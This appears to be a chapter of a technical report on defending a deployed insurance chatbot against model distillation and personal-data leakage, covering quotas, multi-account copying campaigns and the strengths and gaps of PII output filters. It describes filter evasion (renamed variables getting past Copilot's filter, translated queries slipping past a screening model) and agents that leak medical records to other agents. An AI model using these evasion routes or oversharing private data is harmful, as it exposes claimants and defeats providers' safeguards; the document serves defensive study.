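A competitor can copy a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers and training a cheaper model on them. This is called distillation, and AI developers routinely do it with their own models. Distillation without permission most obviously harms the provider.

The evidence is mixed on whether a smaller query budget produces a worse copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six methods of copying a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The copies started from a Llama model with eight billion. With 1,000 queries each, they answered between 56% and 61% of test questions correctly on average.

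The researchers then ran four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Accuracy stayed about the same for the simplest method, which trains the copy directly on the answers. It rose slightly for another and fell for the other two. At 10,000 queries, the copies from the two methods whose accuracy had not fallen also wrote answers much less like the original's.

Volume may still matter. The copies started as capable models, so they may have had little left to learn from more answers, and 10,000 queries is far fewer than companies report from real campaigns. But a provider can't assume that halving a quota halves the value of what a copier collects. One insurer's quota of 6,000 queries a day would cover the experiment's largest query budget within two days.

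*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) also used 10,000 prompts but tested defences that change the answers. It did not test rate limits, but one defence cut off every answer at a maximum length, which is similar to limiting output tokens. The table gives the scores on a mathematics test. Those marked "about" are calculated from the percentage losses Jiang reports.

| Change to the original's answers | Copy's score | Original's own score |
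|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | about 75% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | about 68% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | about 60% |
| Reasoning removed, final answer kept | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt the copy, and it hurt paying customers even more. It didn't lower the copy's score on programming tasks. Both models came from the Qwen family, and the simulated copier made no effort to get around the defences. A more determined copier would probably do better.

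If a strict limit on everyone has too many drawbacks, the provider could restrict only suspicious customers, but it would have to recognise them. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, two detectors flagged a method that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but they mostly missed queries from a fixed pool of ordinary questions, which looked much like normal traffic.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, describe the same difficulty with volume. Heavy legitimate use can look like copying spread over several accounts, so providers keep their detectors cautious and let some copying through. For APIs that return numerical scores, they propose leaving a suspicious account open but adding random noise to its scores. If the noise is new each time, a copier can average it out by repeating the question. When the noise has four times the variance that the copier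 can tolerate, each question takes at least four queries, so a quota of 6,000 queries covers at most 1,500 questions.

That minimum applies to recovering the scores for one question. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved a minimum number of queries for copying a whole model. Their method would also be hard to justify for the insurance assistant, because the noise changes some of the answers at all but the mildest settings. If the provider wrongly suspected an insurer, that insurer would pass the changed answers on to its claimants.

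### Many accounts

A user who reaches the limit on one account can open another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 150,000 from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax. This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, although it says industry partners confirmed some of the attributions.

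The total averages about 670 exchanges per account. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic could see the pattern only when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

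Anthropic later made a similar accusation against operators it linked to Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the company counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages at most about 26 exchanges per account per day. A claims handler might easily ask that many questions in a morning, so no per-account cap could have stopped this campaign without also stopping ordinary customers.

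The same arithmetic applies to personal data. Suppose that one query in 20,000 exposes a record. With a quota of 6,000 queries, the chance that an attacker gets at least one record in a day is

**1 − (1 − 1/20,000)<sup>6,000</sup> ≈ 26%**

With the bucket alone, the attacker could make 172,900 queries and get about nine records, so the quota is a large improvement. But an attacker with 100 accounts, each with its own quota, could make 600,000 queries and get about 30 records.

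Given enough time, a single account can collect as many records as a group of accounts. If it used its full quota every day, it would also collect about 30 records in 100 days, with an 88% chance of getting at least one in the first week. A daily quota doesn't count use from earlier days, so the provider would need a monthly limit or a person to review accounts that are always close to the daily limit.

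Per-tenant limits work better when fake tenants are hard to create. Anyone with an email address and a payment card may be able to open an account with a public API, whereas the fifty insurers have signed contracts with the provider. An attacker might still control hundreds of claimants' logins at one insurer. At 30 answers a day each, 200 logins would use up that insurer's quota of 6,000, and the attacker could then get more answers only by gaining access to other insurers. With access to all fifty, the expected loss would be 15 records a day.

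The provider of a public API has to recreate some of this protection. Anthropic starts many new organisations on lower limits and raises them as they build up a history of use, so a copier needs more accounts to collect the same amount of output. After the February campaigns, Anthropic reported building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also strengthened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These measures help a provider count related accounts together, but only if it recognises the connection, which resellers are paid to hide.

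### Severe answers and heavy users

No quota above zero prevents the first harmful answer. If the assistant shows a claimant's diagnosis to her employer, it makes little difference to her whether the insurer was allowed 6,000 answers that day or 172,900. The same is true of a tool action that can't be undone, such as deleting a case file or paying the wrong person. A provider can set the limit for such actions at zero and require staff to approve each one, but it can't do that for every answer, so it needs an output filter for personal data.

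Lower quotas can also block honest customers' questions, and in a high-risk deployment a refused answer can do harm. Suppose a storm triples the number of questions to one insurer, from 4,000 to 12,000 a day. A quota of 6,000 would leave half of them unanswered in the week when people most need to know what their policies cover and when their claims are due.

Anthropic lets customers request higher limits and offers a support contact for urgent cases. The insurer could make a similar arrangement with the provider and raise its quota to 18,000 after a storm. But a script running at the limit could then receive 18 faulty answers a day instead of 6, and the chance of at least one leaked record would rise from 26% to 59%. The insurer could also keep the lower quota and have its own staff answer the remaining questions, if enough staff are available that week.

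## How PII output filters detect personal data

Unlike a quota, an output filter for personally identifiable information (PII) can stop even the first answer that discloses somebody's data. It works well on data with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but much less well on names and addresses. When wrongful disclosures are rare, most of its alarms can be false.

### Where the personal data comes from

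Personal data can get into an answer in four ways:

- The model memorised it from its training data.
- The system retrieved it. The insurance assistant looks up a claimant's file and adds the text to the model's input. It may pick the wrong file, or repeat more of the right one than it should.
- The user supplied it. A claimant who pastes in a hospital letter may get her own diagnosis back. This is harmless in her own chat, but less so if the insurer stores the conversation where other staff can read it.
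- The model invented it. A made-up phone number may belong to nobody or to a stranger.

For the insurance assistant, retrieval is probably the largest risk, because nearly every answer draws on somebody's records. Restricting access to those records would prevent some leaks, but it would not stop the model from revealing data it memorised. An output filter can catch personal data from any of these sources.

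### How much models memorise

Researchers often test for memorisation by giving a model some text and checking whether it completes an email address or phone number correctly. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests overstate the problem because the prompt often reveals the answer. The researchers studied three mGPT models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could check what it contained.

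For each prompt, they measured how much of the answer it already contained:

**cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer**

Suppose a web page lists a fax number and then a ten-digit phone number that differs only in the last digit. A prompt that includes the fax number already contains nine of the phone number's ten digits, so the cue is 0.9. A model that completes the phone number may have copied the fax number and guessed the last digit.

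In one test, the researchers gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number in the training text. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For email addresses, the average cue score was 0.90 when it succeeded and 0.50 when it failed, and for phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

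The researchers also gave the models a person's name and asked for the email address. The largest model succeeded on 0.06% of prompts, and 143 of its 172 successes were Gmail addresses that could mostly be guessed from the name. The models could similarly guess some addresses that had never been in their training data. When the researchers asked for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without any cue, under 1% of the results were real. Many were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@", but the largest model still produced 2,074 real phone numbers.

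This is good evidence that a correct completion doesn't prove memorisation, but weaker evidence that memorisation is rare in general, because the models are small by current standards and the study covers only their original training. Training a model further on claims files carries a greater risk, since the models that Lee and colleagues trained on clinical notes did memorise email addresses. It also makes little difference to the person concerned whether the model memorised her address or guessed it correctly.

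### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector looks for text in a certain format. A pattern for email addresses might require some letters or digits, an "@", a domain name, a full stop and a short ending such as "com". A pattern for payment cards might accept any run of 12 to 19 digits, but many order and policy numbers also match.

A checksum removes most of these false matches. Payment cards use the Luhn check, which works as follows for the sample number 4111 1111 1111 1111:

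1. Start from the right and double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. Here there are none.
3. Add everything up, including the eight digits that stayed the same: 8 + 14 + 8 = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10, as 30 is.

The number 1234 5678 9012 3456 fails the Luhn check because its total, 64, is not a multiple of 10. About one in ten random strings of digits passes, so the check removes around 90% of accidental matches.

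A number that passes the Luhn check may still not be a card number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, say their detector should ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 when a sentence presents it as an order number, but should flag "My credit card number ends in 4327", even though a Luhn check needs the full number. Their detector therefore relies on context, and they leave checksums to a later step.

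### Named-entity recognisers

Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so filters can detect them with a named-entity recogniser, a model that uses the surrounding words to label pieces of text by type. It can learn to label "Grace" as a person in "Grace called about her claim" but not in "a grace period of 30 days".

Many recognisers label each token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, a complete item, or none of these. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a freely downloadable detector, has eight categories of private data, so it chooses among 4 × 8 + 1 = 33 labels for each token. Other recognisers, like the GLiNER family, let the provider name its own categories, such as "policy number".

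A recogniser also gives each label a score, and the provider sets the threshold score at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more personal data but flags more harmless text.

Commercial systems often combine methods. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) describes two widely used examples. Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source toolkit, combines patterns with a recogniser. Google's commercial data loss prevention (DLP) service, which detects sensitive data leaving an organisation and stops or records it, adds checksums and rules about nearby words. The newer *GLiNER Guard* (2026) still relies mainly on fixed rules for some types of PII.

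### Known records and a second model

An insurer's customer records already list the data it most needs to protect. A filter can strip the spaces and brackets from a phone number in an answer and look it up in an index of customers' numbers. The index can store codes computed from the numbers with a secret key, so that a thief who steals the index can't read the numbers.

Unlike pattern matching, this method can identify whose data an answer contains, so the filter can let through a number that belongs to the claimant in the chat and block one that belongs to another customer. But the index won't include a witness whose name appears only in a pasted letter, and a common name may match the wrong person.

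A provider can also use a second language model to check the answer for personal data. This model can use the whole context, and it might even detect a description that fits only one person without a name or number. But it is slower and more expensive, and an attacker may try to manipulate it.

The judge can also leak data. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found during development that their judge tended to repeat its instructions and write long responses, which could have exposed the data again. They instructed it not to quote or explain anything and to return only a verdict, a confidence score and a replacement message.

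### What the filter does with a match

Once the filter finds personal data, the provider has several options.

| Action | What the claimant sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | "Call the garage on [PHONE NUMBER]" | She may need the number |
| Replace | A realistic but invented number | She may call it |
| Block | A message that the assistant can't answer | She loses the harmless part too |
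| Send to a person | An answer that staff have checked | She has to wait, and another person reads the data |

Replacing personal data with invented details suits text that analysts or other models will study later. Albanese and colleagues used this method on customer-service conversations that contained synthetic PII. Their language model removed 99% of the PII, compared with 56% for Presidio and 65% for Google's service. After the researchers mapped the invented details back to the originals, another model could answer 96% of the questions that depended on them.

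The same method would be dangerous in the insurance assistant. The researchers told their model to replace all numbers, including dates, so it would change a claimant's deadline and payment amount. Such a broad instruction also makes high recall much easier to achieve.

A provider may choose a different action for each type of data, and a wrong label can then trigger the wrong action. In one synthetic German sentence that Hsu and Berlin tested, one detector labelled a card number as a tax number and another labelled it as a phone number. A filter that relied on the second detector would have let the card number through if it blocked card numbers but only recorded phone numbers.

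Most chat assistants stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it, which makes filtering harder. The filter can't run the Luhn check on a 16-digit card number until it has the last digit, and by then the claimant could have read the other 15. The server therefore needs to hold the newest text in a buffer until the filter has checked it.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and the buffer holds 25. The answer starts half a second late and then appears at the normal speed. If a judge has to read a complete answer of 400 tokens, the claimant waits eight seconds plus the time the judge takes to check it. The provider could check one sentence at a time, but the judge might then miss a disclosure spread over two sentences.

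### Recall and false positives

Recall is the share of real cases a filter finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The provider can't work out from these two rates alone how many of the flags will be right, because that also depends on how common real cases are.

Suppose that 1,000 of the insurance assistant's 200,000 daily answers wrongly disclose PII. This is far more than the five a day in the earlier example. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the filter gives these results:

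| | Wrongful disclosures | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,990 | 2,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 197,010 | 197,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 950 ÷ 2,940, or 32%. About two in three flags are wrong because there are 199 harmless answers for every harmful one.

Each of the fifty insurers would still have one wrongful disclosure a day on average. If the filter blocked every flagged answer, each insurer would also lose about 40 harmless answers a day. If staff instead spent a minute checking each flag, they would need 49 hours a day in total across the fifty insurers.

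A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false flags to 199 and raise precision to 83%, if recall stayed the same. But lowering the false-positive rate usually means raising the threshold, which also lowers recall. If recall fell to 80%, the filter would miss 200 disclosures instead of 50.

Now suppose only five answers a day disclose PII. The filter would still flag about 2,000 harmless answers, so only about one flag in 420 would be right. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop checking flags carefully.

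The 1% rate may be too low for this assistant, because many of its harmless answers contain PII. If 20% of all answers correctly give a claimant her own phone number or policy number, a detector that finds them all will flag about 40,000 answers a day. Researchers usually count these flags as successes because the detector found an identifier, but the insurer would count most of them as false alarms. It therefore needs the index of known records to let a claimant see her own data.

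### Leaks in reasoning traces

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ahrend and colleagues tested whether this reasoning repeats personal data from the prompt. They tested Claude Opus, o3, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral. They put synthetic English examples of 11 types of PII into prompts, from names and job titles to card numbers and US social security numbers. They then asked for the data 100 times per type and model, and counted any repetition in the reasoning or the answer as a leak.

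On average, the models leaked the data 52.3% of the time when asked a plain question and 86.3% of the time when asked to reason step by step. Llama's leak rate for card numbers rose from 0% to 91%, while Claude Opus leaked no card numbers with either prompt. The reasoning prompt also required a structured answer, so reasoning alone may not explain the whole increase. A provider that filters only the final answer but displays or stores the reasoning would still miss many of these leaks.

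The researchers then tried five detectors on the output. The table gives their average recall and a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. The score gives card and social security numbers nine times the weight of names and job titles.

| Detector | Recall | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple classifier based on words | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a named-entity recogniser | 56% | 0.84 |
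| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 |

The Opus judge found the most PII, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive types. The patterns had no rules for names, job titles, companies or sex, which partly explains their low recall.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The Opus judge caught every leak from Mixtral but only 52% of those from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts the data in contexts that detectors don't recognise. A provider that switches to a new model therefore can't assume that its existing filter will work as well.

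### Retrieved records in five languages

The insurance assistant is closer to the system that Li, Fan and Zhuang tested in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The researchers wrote 100 synthetic English documents, each with one piece of PII. They played an attacker who knew a detail that identified a document, such as a case number, and asked for the PII in three ways in each of five languages.

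The output filter used patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. None of the 60 documents with these types of PII leaked in any language, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The other 40 documents contained names or addresses, for which the filter had no pattern. The table shows how many of these leaked in response to at least one of the three questions, before and after the researchers added a language model to screen the questions.

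| Language of the question | Leaked with the output filter alone | Leaked with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% |
| German | 77.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% |

Swahili questions caused the least leakage at first, partly because the system retrieved the right document less often. But the screening model blocked only 77% of them, compared with 100% of the English ones. The researchers suggest that machine translation made the attacker's intent harder for the screening model to detect, while the answering model could still infer it from the retrieved document.

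These results may depend on the set-up, because the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated the questions, screened them and wrote the answers. The researchers also asked no harmless questions, so they couldn't measure false positives. A Mistral model used for screening blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 questions, but on this test a model that blocked every question would have scored slightly higher.

### Results for current detectors

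Hsu and Berlin of Cisco compared their own detector with three open ones in October 2026. They first ran all four on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations for any one type of PII. A filter that covers 12 types could therefore wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, close to the rate in the insurance example. They then measured recall on synthetic text. The table shows some of the results on the AI4Privacy dataset, with a dash where they had no fair comparison.

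| Type of PII | Cisco's detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

Cisco's detector had an advantage, because a language model had relabelled both the detector's training data and the test data according to Hsu and Berlin's own definitions. Against the dataset's original labels, the same output scored 24% recall for social security numbers instead of 92%. Many of the original labels seem doubtful. One marks "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that never mentions a passport. But when two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels, they chose the new ones only about 70% of the time.

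Results for the same detector also vary greatly between datasets. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as state of the art. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 85% recall and 86% precision on AI4Privacy. On synthetic medical text, recall was 82%, but precision was only 32%. On synthetic financial text in English, recall was 49%. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall and 62% precision on 100 synthetic examples supplied with the detector.

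Uppala warns engineers to expect false-positive rates of 40% to 55% outside finance. These rates appear to be the share of flags that are wrong, so they don't imply that the detector would flag half of all harmless answers.

The most sensitive data can be the hardest to find. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found 7% of highly sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of items that appeared only in part.

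Detection also depends on language. Among card, social security and tax numbers with undisputed labels, Hsu and Berlin's detector found all of the English examples but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

All the recall figures for Cisco's detector, and those from Uppala's medical and financial tests, come from synthetic text, so recall on real text could be higher or lower. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested a detector on real legal and medical documents after training it only on synthetic ones. The detector had the best overall score of those compared, though its developers name precision as its main weakness.

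For the insurance assistant, 95% recall therefore looks realistic for email addresses but optimistic for names, addresses and medical details. At the 82% recall Uppala measured on synthetic medical text, the filter would miss 180 of the 1,000 wrongful disclosures each day instead of 50.

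## What PII output filters miss

Even a filter that found every name, address, phone number and policy number in the insurance assistant's answers could miss private information. Suppose a claimant who was in a car accident asks why her payment is taking so long, and the assistant replies that the insurer is still waiting for a report from the other driver's alcohol clinic. The filter masks nothing, because the answer contains no identifier. But the two drivers exchanged names at the roadside, so the claimant now knows that a man she can name has been to an alcohol clinic.

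Better recall would not have helped him, because the filter detects identifiers and the harm depends on what the reader can work out about a person.

### Altered text

A filter that looks for exact copies of private text will miss copies with small changes. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, using a filter that blocked every exact match it was defined to catch. They indexed every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in a public set of training text. Whenever a model was about to complete one of those sequences, the filter made it choose a different token.

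The models still produced close copies of their training text, misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and" before continuing the memorised passage. Many of the copies that got through the filter were lists of numbers.

The researchers also tested GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, which had a filter against suggestions that matched public code. Copilot would not complete a famous function from the game Quake from its original opening lines, but when the researchers translated the variable names into French, it wrote out the rest with French names. Counting near-copies as well as exact ones increased the measured rate of memorisation by up to two times, although the researchers warn that their test misses some near-copies and wrongly flags other text as near-copies.

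Those models are old, and PII filters don't usually compare answers with training text, but the insurer's index of known records has the same weakness. It will miss a phone number that the assistant spells out in words unless someone has written a rule to convert them to digits. Nobody can write a rule for every paraphrase of a diagnosis, such as "she has to inject insulin before meals".

### Identification by combination

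Details that are harmless separately can identify someone together. For example, a claimant might ask an insurer's AI assistant whether the insurer ever accepts late claims. The assistant might reply that last year it accepted a late house fire claim from a teacher in her forties in the same town because she was being treated for depression at the time. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how many people in the town fit that description.

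| Detail | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in the town | – | 40,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 20,000 |
| In her forties | 1 in 5 | 4,000 |
| Teacher | 1 in 40 | 100 |
| House fire last year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

If the details are unrelated, an average of only 0.1 other people in the town would fit them by chance, so there is about a 90% chance that the teacher is the only one. Her neighbours already know about her job and the fire, and they would learn about her depression from the answer.

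If the filter masked the name of the town, the same details would fit about 125 people in a country with 50 million adults. That would make it harder for a stranger to identify the person, but a neighbour who remembers the fire may still guess correctly.

The problem is well known from structured data. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify about 87% of the US population. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well language models with web search can identify people from ordinary text. They chose 822 people who had described their work on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model wrote a fictional interview with each person based on those pages, and the researchers removed the direct identifiers. They then told other models to identify each interviewee.

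The comparison of defences used 143 interviews that at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified. The table shows the set-ups' average success rate after each change to the text.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds and removes identifying phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% |
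| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the transcripts, the most successful model, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. Wen and Li explain that most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role combined with a project and a time period. False details protected interviewees better than masking on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

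The success rates would be lower for most people, because everyone in the study had published details about themselves. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a study that found a low risk of language models re-identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions. Insurance claimants are probably more like the people in those cases. However, the person most interested in a claimant's file may be an employer or a former partner, who could identify the claimant without a web search.

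### Private facts that a reader can infer

An answer can also reveal a private fact about someone the reader already knows. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that write to other people on a user's behalf. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes. It never mentions the condition, but it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, so the travel coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes.

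The researchers gave each model an invented user's stored memories, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, religion or low income. The model then replied to a routine message about travel, meals or a meeting. Another model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the three records:

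**inferred leakage = share guessed with the records − share guessed without them**

The count includes only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. The table shows the results with the models instructed not to overshare.

| Model | Named the attribute | Allowed a reader to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
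| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A filter that blocked every reply naming the attribute would have blocked none of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies, yet a reader could infer the attribute in a quarter of cases. These figures are pessimistic because a case counted as a leak if a reader could infer the attribute from any one of five replies. When the reader had one guess per reply instead of three, the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 21.0%.

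Masking the records before the model reads them may not help much either. Removing the name of the condition but leaving the surrounding facts hardly changed the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was 25.3%. A model can still infer the condition from a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitors, even if the record no longer says "type 1 diabetes".

Some hints are unavoidable. A garage has to know if a customer needs a replacement car with hand controls, and it will infer a disability from that. Other hints come only from careless wording. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the hotel room has a fridge without mentioning medication. They also propose having a second model remove unnecessary hints from a reply, or giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, but they tested neither.

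Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of leak. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published work they reviewed was on indirect inference of personal attributes.

### Facts assembled over many answers

A filter that checks each answer separately can miss a disclosure spread over several. Suppose the assistant reveals the teacher's details in three answers about the same claim. The first says that the claimant is a woman in her forties, which fits 4,000 people in the town. The second says that she is a teacher, which fits 1,000, and the third mentions the fire, which fits 40. Each answer looks safe by itself, but someone who knows that all three concern one claim can combine them and again narrow the claimant down to a single likely person.

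*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a series of ordinary remarks can reveal. The researchers collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the users (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts because the users had never tried to hide.

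Only 47.7% of the personal details in Wen and Li's interviews came up in the first of eight rounds of questions, so a check on the first answer alone would have missed more than half of them. Neither study tested an output filter on a live series of answers, so the size of this risk for the insurance assistant is unknown.

The provider could record what the assistant has told each user about each claim and check every new answer against that record. But the record would be another store of personal data to protect, and an attacker could evade the check by spreading questions over several logins.

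### The right recipient

Whether disclosing a phone number is a leak depends on who receives it. If an insurance claimant has asked a garage to repair her car, the garage needs her number to arrange a time. But if her former partner is still named on an old joint policy and asks the assistant for her number, disclosing it could put her in danger. A filter that uses pattern matching or named-entity recognition will treat both answers alike because the digits are the same.

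Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, defines privacy as a flow of information that suits the norms of its setting. A patient can properly share her diagnosis with her doctor, but the doctor would break those norms by passing it to her employer.

A filter that has no information about the recipient can't apply such norms, so the provider has to set access rights on the records first. For the insurance assistant, this could work as follows:

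1. The server identifies the user from the login, and ignores anything the user writes about who they are.
2. It looks up which claims this user may see, and which parts of each claim.
3. It retrieves only those parts and gives them to the model.
4. The filter compares any identifiers in the answer with the same list of permitted data.

If the former partner's login can't retrieve the new phone number, the model can't repeat it from the file, however cleverly he asks.

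Access rights work less well on free text. A claims handler may have written one note that explains the delay in the accident claim and also mentions the alcohol clinic. The claimant is entitled to see only the explanation, so the insurer would have to store the two facts separately or have someone write a version of the note that is safe to show her. Access rights also don't stop an employee who is allowed to see every file from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity.

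### Links, tool calls and logs

Personal data can leave the system without appearing in the text that a user reads. An assistant may include a claim number in a link's address, and the website receives the number when the user clicks. An assistant that can use tools may send a whole customer record to a garage's booking system when the garage needed only a name and a time. Logs often hold the user's question, the retrieved records and the model's original answer, so a number that the filter masked on the screen may still be readable in the log.

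El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured some of these hidden leaks in systems where one AI agent divides a task among others. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about health, finance, law and company business, each with private data and a list of the items the task required. In one workflow, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

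Across 4,979 runs with five models, private data that the task didn't require appeared in:

- the final output in 27.2% of runs;
- the agents' shared memory in 46.7%;
- messages between agents in 68.8%.

In 41.7% of runs, the final output contained no private data, but the agents' messages or memory did. A single agent had a higher leak rate in its final output, at 43.2%. Dividing the work among agents therefore made the final output look safer while spreading private data further inside the system.

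These figures use a strict definition of a leak, which includes passing an unnecessary detail to another agent in the same company even if no outsider sees it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by current standards. El Yagoubi and colleagues list tool calls, logs and stored files as further channels for leaks, but their large-scale results don't cover them.

The provider can reduce these risks by filtering what the assistant sends to each tool, masking data before it enters a log, and deleting logs once nobody needs them. The garage's booking system could also reject any field it doesn't need.

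### Blocking too much

A provider that responds to these gaps with a stricter filter will block more harmless answers. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. Many people can share a name, so an insurer that blocked "John Smith" after a complaint would prevent every customer called John Smith from getting answers that include his name.

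A refusal can itself disclose personal data. If the assistant says "I can find no claim" for most names but "I can't discuss this person" for one, the user can infer that this person has a claim. The assistant should give the same reply in both cases.

Albanese and colleagues tested how heavy deletion affects the usefulness of customer-service conversations. One method removed 98% of the PII by deleting any word that a language model found hard to predict. Using the redacted conversations, another model correctly answered only 26% of the questions about names and similar details, compared with 52% after redaction by Presidio, which had removed much less. The test used only 50 conversations, but the difference is large. In the insurance assistant, a filter that deleted every reference to health would stop a claimant from finding out why the insurer had refused her own medical claim.

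Telling a model not to overshare seems to reduce leakage with little loss of usefulness. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this instruction lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of inferred leakage from 40.8% to 25.2%. The share of its replies that met all the user's relevant requirements fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%.

### European guidance

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

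The opinion describes several kinds of measures that a provider can offer as evidence: limiting the personal data it collects for training, making that data less identifiable, taking steps to prevent extraction, and showing that the model resists current attacks. The EDPB doesn't present this list as complete or compulsory, and it leaves national authorities to decide case by case. An output filter could help with queries, but it does nothing against someone who can run a copy of the model without it.

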